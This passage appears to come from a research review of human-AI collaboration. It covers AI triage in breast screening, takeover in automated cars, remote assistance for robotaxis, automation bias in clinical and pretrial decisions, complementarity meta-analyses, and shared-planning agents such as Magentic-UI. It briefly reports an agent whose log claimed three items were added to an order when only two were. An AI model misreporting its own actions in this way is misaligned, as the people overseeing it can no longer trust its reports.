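The best evidence on sorting cases by risk comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which examinations need a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and early results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

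In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10:

- *One radiologist* read each examination with a score from 1 to 9, which comes to about 48,900 of the 53,043 women.
- *Two radiologists* read each of the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10 (7.2 percent).
- *Two radiologists* also read the examinations without a score. There were 368 of these, 342 because the software failed and 26 because the women had repeat images taken and the trial's technical set-up sent those to standard reading.

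In the comparison group, two radiologists read everything without AI, except for 30 women whose repeat images went through the AI procedure. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
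| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost no additional false positives. (The reading totals seem to include the consensus meetings.)

A screening programme could find more harmless cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent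 or more and narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. These rates imply that screening missed about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without (interval cancers). Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and little from the roughly 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of those 76 would never have harmed anyone, the gain is partly overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

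MASAI is weaker evidence for deferral in general than its size suggests. A radiologist looked at every mammogram and made the final decision, so the trial doesn't show what happens when no person checks the cases containing a system's unsuspected errors. The AI also advised the radiologists by showing them its scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. The trial can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of the sorting.

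The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping that a low score would make a reader less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make a reader less likely to miss a cancer. In signal detection terms, the score moves the reader's threshold. This helps when the score is right, but a woman with a cancer and a low score gets only one reader, who has been told that her risk is low. Some women with cancer do get low scores. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers that scored lower were probably not visible yet, so a second reader might not have found them either.

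### Taking over a car

A driver taking over from an automated car has less time than a radiologist reading a deferred mammogram, because the car is moving. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road. When the car can no longer handle the driving, it alerts the driver to take over. The Uber operator in Tempe, by contrast, was supposed to watch the road the whole time.

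The request means the driver doesn't have to notice when to take over, but it must come early enough for them to put down the phone, look up, understand the traffic and act. If the driver doesn't respond, UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to keep driving and normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

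Most drivers can take back control of an automated car within ten seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something else, and faster in urgent situations. Some drivers take much longer than the average. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers with no particular reason to hurry took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control.

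Drivers can also have control of a car before they are driving it well. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control, which is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. A carmaker that reports only how quickly drivers take hold of the wheel is measuring the easier part of the takeover. Drivers may react differently on a real road, where people can get hurt.

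A takeover request also depends on the car detecting its limits in time, which the Uber car failed to do. When a danger is sudden, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

### Advising a car from a distance

When a driverless taxi needs help, it usually sends a question to a remote assistant and continues to drive itself. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, calls its service fleet response and compared it in 2024 to phoning a friend. A car that meets an unusual set of traffic cones might send its camera views and a question about whether a lane is closed. The assistant can answer or suggest a path. According to Waymo, the car treats the reply as additional information and remains in control throughout.

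In Singh and Szajnfarber's scheme, the assistant is a human-under-the-loop and a driver who takes the wheel is along the loop. The practical difference is mostly time. The car handles braking and steering and can wait for the assistant's answer, so the assistant doesn't need quick reflexes or a perfect video link. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers, would bring back the problems of takeover and add a network delay.

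But waiting is safe only if the car has stopped in a suitable place. A taxi that waits for an answer in a junction obstructs traffic. The assistant can also give a wrong answer, and although the car can overrule it, the car can presumably also reject correct advice.

### How handing over fails

Confident errors are the hardest failure to fix, because the system doesn't ask a person for help. According to the research that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, language models rarely express doubt unprompted and tend to be strongly overconfident when asked how sure they are. Asking several models is only a partial fix. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate exam questions over four rounds, and in 586 cases all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

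A system that acts whenever the models agree would have acted on all 586 answers that every model had wrong. Wang and colleagues added a conformal check, which flagged 81.9 percent of them for a person, but the system would still have acted on the other 106 or so. Simple thresholds on probability caught a similar share, so the advantages of the conformal method are its statistical guarantee and the list of candidate answers it gives the person.

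The shop can estimate the number of confident errors by checking a random sample, as with selective approval. Checking 45 of the agent's 900 decisions each day would find one or two errors on average, so it would hardly reduce the total.

The opposite failure is asking a person too often. A designer can always make a system safer on paper by having it ask more often, and some methods can't avoid frequent requests. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, which used a simple model and little training data, the system deferred about 60 percent of cases or more at every setting. A person who receives that many cases is not much better off than the clerk who approves every request.

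Requests can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog and that cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

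Staffing for the average number of requests doesn't work, because an event that makes one car need help makes them all need it, and the requests arrive together just when a delay does the most harm. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so about eight assistants are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants.

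Finally, the person may get the case without its context. Punzi and colleagues give the example of an online forum, where a message may be ironic or refer to an event outside the platform. A moderator who sees only the flagged sentence may know less than the people who read the whole conversation. A shortlist can similarly mislead. Ren and colleagues assume the person will halt the robot if the right action is missing from the list, but someone shown two options may just pick the better one.

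In the shop, the agent might ask the clerk, "Is this receipt genuine?" The clerk looks at it and correctly says yes, but doesn't know that the customer received a refund on it last week, so the shop pays twice. The clerk has time to read the customer's history only if the agent sends it with the question.

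## Advice from the system, decision by a person

An agent that sends the clerk a customer's history could also send its own view of the case, such as "probably a duplicate claim, refuse". This is decision support, in which the system advises and a person decides. The clerk weighs the advice along with the receipt, the letter and anything else they know about the customer.

Decision support resembles approval, because in both the person sees the system's answer and makes the final decision. But an approving clerk only has to let a finished decision through or stop it, while an advised clerk starts from a request and has to produce the decision. The advised clerk can therefore carry on if the agent breaks down, perhaps more slowly, whereas the approving clerk would have nothing to approve. A badly designed form can erase this difference by opening with the agent's answer already filled in,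 because a clerk in a hurry will just submit it, which amounts to approval.

### Who really decides

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* distinguishes the two arrangements in its title by who has the authority to decide. A video recommender still chooses the next video after a person corrects it. But if an AI system warns a doctor that a patient prescribed oral steroids for a knee injury has diabetes, the doctor can change the prescription or decide that relieving acute pain matters more. The doctor could also treat the patient without the system.

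A judge who almost always follows a risk score is harder to classify. Such scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge has all the authority, and courts decided these cases long before risk scores existed. But suppose the judge's decisions match the score in 97 of 100 cases. Like a high approval rate, this record could come from a judge who studies every file or from one who reads only the score.

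A court could test whether judges follow a score or would have made the same decision without it by computing the score in every case but showing it only in a random half. Showing the score changes little if judges match it in 94 percent of the cases where they can't see it, but if they match it in only 70 percent, showing it changes the decision in roughly a quarter of the cases where they see it.

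*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a design like this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant produced a suggestion in every consultation but displayed it in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they couldn't. Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the advice, so obedience doesn't explain a large part of their agreement with it. The 17-point difference may be due to obedience, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

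An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions seem to have determined many of the ratings, even though the radiologists had full authority over them.

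### When two do better than the better one

If a person decides, the accuracy of the AI system alone doesn't show how good the decisions will be. Let H be the share of cases the person gets right alone, A the share the AI gets right alone, and J the share the person gets right with the AI's advice. The advice improves the person if J is greater than H. Complementarity is a stricter condition:

J > max(H, A)

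Suppose the clerk alone gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no requests wrong and the agent alone gets 10 wrong. How well they can do together depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Agent errs only where the clerk does | Mostly different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 72 |
| Only the agent right | 10 | 18 |
| Only the clerk right | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| **Fewest errors possible together** | **10** | **2** |
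| **Errors if the clerk picks at random when they disagree** | **15** | **15** |

In the left column, the agent is right whenever the clerk is, so the pair can at best match the agent. In the right column, the pair could cut the errors to two, but only if someone can tell which one is right in each of the 26 cases where they disagree. To beat the agent alone, the clerk has to pick the correct answer in at least 19 of those cases.

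Picking at random gives 15 errors in both columns, halfway between the clerk's 20 and the agent's 10. So even careless use of good advice can improve a person's results and still leave them worse than the agent's alone. A study that compares only the clerk with and without advice would report a success.

That success still matters if the shop can't let the agent decide alone, for example for legal or ethical reasons. If the shop can, it needs to know whether decisions are better with the clerk than with the agent alone.

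### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few involved generative AI. They yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

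On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). There was a loss on tasks in which people chose between set options (g = −0.27) and a gain on tasks in which they created something (g = 0.19), though too few experiments covered creation tasks to rule out zero effect.

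Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The percentages are shares of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The scores are consistent with this. Someone choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's would score 64 percent on the reviews and 77 percent on the birds, and the participants beat those scores by 5 and 13 points. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the meta-analysis didn't measure how well people judged the advice.

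### Trials with stronger models

If this explanation is right, complementarity should become rarer as models improve, because people will be ahead on fewer tasks. For example, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67 percent of early emergency-room cases, compared with 50 to 55 percent for physicians.

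The newer evidence mostly shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the new review covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

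The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only a small sample of the AI agents' work, 30 papers per stage. Both reviews compare the pair with whichever member scored higher in the same experiment, which makes the standard slightly too hard to meet when their scores are close. That bias is unlikely to explain the large losses where the AI was well ahead.

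Four studies with doctors allow the same three-way comparison, all using written cases:

- Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone, in a randomised trial that *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases with 70 clinicians. They had instructed GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, point out disagreements and criticise both.
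- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants difficult kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing advice with cited sources.

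| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 88% |

The last figure comes from 192 of the 320 questions, so it is only roughly comparable. Doctors improved clearly with AI in three of the four studies but didn't outperform the AI alone in any. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

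In the kidney trial, most of the loss came from people rejecting good advice. Participants began with a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and corrected only 85 of them. One of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Those 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so wrong advice probably misled people at a higher rate than one in 69.

Another possible reason for the gap is that some doctors get worse answers because they type in a few words instead of pasting in the whole case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested this with chat logs from two randomised trials. No approach was associated with higher scores, whether doctors pasted the whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries.

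*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found an exception to this pattern. GPT-4o alone answered 71 percent of problems correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. The study also found that they were not simply copying its answers. So complementarity is possible even when the AI is stronger than the person, though the doctors' results suggest it is hard to achieve when a person decides whether to accept the AI's suggestion.

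There is much less evidence from real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who often have no senior doctor to ask. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate suggested fewer failures with AI but was also compatible with no effect. Officers with AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

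The officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated about 92 percent of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases and partly in another 57.3 percent. The experts considered their choice justified in only 28.4 percent. A system can do little for patients if clinicians ignore its most urgent advice, though some of the advice may have been impractical for reasons that reviewers couldn't see in the record.

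### Explanations

An explanation could help a person tell good advice from bad, which complementarity requires, but it could also make bad advice more convincing. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

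Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a single diagnosis and little or no explanation, and 2.5 points higher with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, but either of these differences could be due to chance.

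But the formats also changed how often GPT-4 was right. It was right in 80 percent of the cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75 percent with the single diagnosis and 65 percent with the list, counting only its top choice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. It remained significant when they used all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness.

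The reasoning also didn't seem to help radiologists spot errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the step-by-step version 30.4 percent of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6 percent. They followed the top item in the list 80 percent of the time. The list of alternatives made radiologists less likely to doubt the diagnosis, perhaps because it looked as if someone had already considered the other options.

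Citations can mislead in a similar way. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes started with the right answer and then received wrong advice from the system. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the questions with convincing but wrong citations may have been harder. Citations helped when the system was right. Physicians then corrected 77 percent of their wrong answers if they saw support and 34 percent if they didn't. Overall, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right after the advice and 23 from right to wrong.

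Explanations may work better if people also learn how their decisions turned out. The refund clerk, for example, would need to know which refusals customers successfully appealed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 370 effect sizes from the first meta-analysis and found this combination promising, but few experiments have tested it directly.

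### Confidence displays

A confidence display gives the person a reason to check some advice more closely than the rest. Like explanations, it made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The display can't help much when it shows a language model's overconfident estimates.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used a different source of confidence. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence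 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the traffic light was closer to a second opinion than to a display of the model's own confidence. The trial also can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. Half of the cases contained a planted error, a far higher rate than a useful product would have. With rarer errors, most red lights might be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

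Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from an AI system's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a related trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. If they see the advice first, they may never form a view of their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

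Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's answer before giving their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. Overall scores were 85 percent for the AI-first group and 82 percent for the doctor-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

The AI's advice was not independent in the group where doctors decided first, so this result doesn't show that deciding first is a bad idea. Doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case by itself first, but its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A doctor who has missed something then gets a second opinion that repeats the mistake. Designers can prevent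 this by withholding the doctor's answer from the model until it has given its own.

Deciding before seeing the advice can also become a formality. In the kidney trial, participants who knew advice was coming got 25.4 percent of cases right on their first attempt, while the group without AI got 37.2 percent. The groups may have differed by chance, but people probably put less work into an answer they expect to revise. In the shop, a clerk could enter "refuse" for every request and then copy the agent's answer.

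### Risk scores and fairness

All these trials measure decisions against a right answer. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial also has to weigh the risk against the person's liberty, job and family, and no score includes those. Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how seeing a risk score affects such decisions.

*Disparate Interactions* (2019) asked online participants to predict how likely real defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, so there was no complementarity. The score also led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. An audit of the score alone would have missed this disparity because it arose from how people used the score.

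A larger experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021, asked 2,140 people to make the decisions themselves. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In a second setting, government loans for home improvements, they became more cautious without being told to, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent.

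The participants were members of the public, and experienced judges might react differently. A court could test this by showing judges the score in a random half of cases, then comparing how many people they detain in each half and whether the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants is wider when judges see the score.

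## Work shared between people and AI systems

In joint work, a person and an AI system each do parts of a task and adjust to what the other does, whereas an adviser leaves the work to somebody else. Suppose a clerk and an AI agent rewrite a shop's returns page together. The clerk shortens the opening, the agent changes the later paragraphs to match, and the clerk notices from those changes that the page never mentions gifts.

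People also use "working with AI" for looser arrangements, so it helps to separate them:

- *Fixed division of labour.* The clerk always writes the rules and the agent always translates them. Each does part of the task, but neither adjusts to the other.
- *Delegation.* The clerk asks the agent to write the paragraph on warranties and carries on with the rest. The person chooses what to hand over, whereas in deferral the system does.
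- *Mixed initiative.* Either side may start something, interrupt or ask. The agent may point out, unprompted, that two paragraphs contradict each other, and the clerk may stop it halfway through a sentence.

### When the system should take the initiative

Mixed initiative needs a rule for when the system should act unprompted. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked one out for LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in the calendar. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. With p as the probability that the user wants it:

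expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The system chooses the option with the highest expected value. Here are some invented values for an agent that might correct a contradiction on the returns page:

| | Clerk wants the change | Clerk doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make the change | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the agent should do nothing if p is below 25 percent, ask if it is between 25 and 80 percent, and make the change if it is above 80 percent. An agent that couldn't ask should make the change if p is above about 56 percent. Chow's rule also accounts for the burden of asking, but it deals with uncertainty about the right answer rather than about what the person wants.

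The values depend on the situation. An unwanted change does more harm when the clerk is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts. When the clerk is in a hurry, doing nothing does more harm, so the agent should act sooner. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer when messages were long. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week, which was less helpful but less likely to be wrong.

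### What each party needs from the other

Many designs for joint work between a person and a robot only divide the task between them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object in *Coactive Design* that this leaves out the coordination that makes the work joint. They start from interdependence, the relationships that the parties rely on to manage what each needs from the other.

Some of these needs are "hard", because one party can't do the task without the other. Others are "soft", as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling the soft ones well often distinguishes a great team from a good one.

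Meeting one need can create another. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the dog needs the person to indicate where to go. Similarly, when an agent writes half of a returns page for a clerk, the clerk has a new task, which is to explain what the page should contain.

Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements, and each applies in both directions. A party is observable if the other can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task. It is predictable if the other can rely on its actions when planning their own. It is directable if the other can influence what it does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. For the returns page, this might mean:

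| | What the clerk needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | It marks its changes and shows which paragraph it is working on | It can read the clerk's edits as they happen, with the reasons for them |
| **Predictable** | It keeps to its own paragraphs | The clerk finishes a paragraph before handing it over |
| **Directable** | It stops at once and can undo a single change | The clerk answers its questions and considers its warnings |

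Designers of most products focus more on the middle column, but failures in the right-hand column can cause just as much trouble. Suppose the clerk cuts the return period from 30 days to 28 while the agent is writing the section on gifts from an earlier copy. The finished page then gives both periods. The agent would have written 28 if instructed, so it was directable enough, but it could not observe the clerk's edit.

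The same thing happens in a shared program when a programmer renames a function and the agent keeps using the old name. The program will probably fail as soon as somebody runs it, but a returns page with two deadlines gives no such signal until a customer complains.

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each quality for the task rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

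### Writing the plan together

Some newer systems let the person and the agent write a plan together and then split its steps, whereas a person who approves a finished plan can only accept or refuse it. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, does this for tasks that involve browsing the web, running code and editing files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how the agent first asks about anything unclear and then proposes a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't carry out any of them until the user accepts the plan. For example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger can correct the plan before the agent spends ten minutes on the wrong website.

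During the work, the user can pause the agent, take over its browser and hand it back. The agent can also interrupt the user, but its instructions allow this only after its attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at that rule by trying out the system, because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt. Learning to defer is easier in this respect, since past cases show whether the person or the system was right.

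To measure the value of a user's help, they ran the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web searches, files or code. A language model played the user:

- The agent alone completed 30.3 percent of the tasks.
- With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6 percent.
- With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, it completed 51.9 percent, and it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks.

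Most of the 21.6-point gain could have come from tasks where the simulated user supplied the final answer. It did this whenever the agent gave none, which happened in 18 percent of tasks in the last condition, and the human-written plans often contained the answer. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an older model. By July 2025 the best autonomous systems scored about 80 percent on GAIA's separate test questions, which leaves much less room for a helper to improve the score.

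Twelve people used Magentic-UI for three errands at once: ordering a pizza, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They rated its usability at 74.58 out of 100, though only five said they would like to use it often. Many edited the agent's plan before it ran, usually to add a preference. The agent was harder to direct once it had started. Changes made then did not always take effect, and one participant said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

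The results were worse than the usability score suggests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appear to be the same sessions. Not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, participants working with the agent got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the agent had added only two.

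Participants found the log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People can use a detailed log to observe what an agent does only if the log is accurate and they can find the important line in it.

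Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, goes further in splitting the work. Its agent proposes a plan inside the user's project notes and assigns each step to itself or to the user. The user can reassign steps, correct the result of any step and rerun the rest. The agent waits when the plan reaches one of the user's steps, such as choosing the key papers.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat), but their ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent more of the session correcting or adding to the agent's results (15 percent, against 3 percent with the chat) and less time just reading them. The study did not measure whether the research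 got better.

In these 90-minute sessions, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. One often took the last step because it concerned the idea in the project that nobody had tried before. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a pattern, but the change suggests that people need some time with an agent before they can divide work with it sensibly.

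### AI in place of a colleague

Larger experiments have tested what happens when an AI system takes the place of a human partner. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran one with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one technical specialist, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators who did not know the conditions scored the 550 proposals. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of one person without AI:

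| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 0 | 0.37 |
| **Two people** | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person when the first already had AI barely improved performance, though the estimates are uncertain enough that there may be a modest benefit. AI also seemed to provide some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. Technical staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they had AI. People with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task, and less anxiety and frustration.

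The proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long. People working alone wrote roughly 890 words with AI and 380 without it. The evaluators did not know who had used AI, but they may have rewarded the extra length. The groups with AI had also received an hour's training in using the tool. The experiment can't show complementarity, because no group consisted of AI alone. It shows that AI can replace part of what a colleague adds to a proposal in one day, but a colleague contributes more than that over a year.

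*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) examines how work changes when one partner is an AI agent. In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 online participants with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could write messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad.

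People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more ads each than people in human pairs. A human pair still produced about a third more ads in total than one person with AI, because it had two people working. Ju and Aral point out that nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent helped. Part of the difference in output per person may come from the time two people take to agree, since both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission.

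Independent raters using a seven-point scale scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI texts were also more similar to one another. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or reading time.

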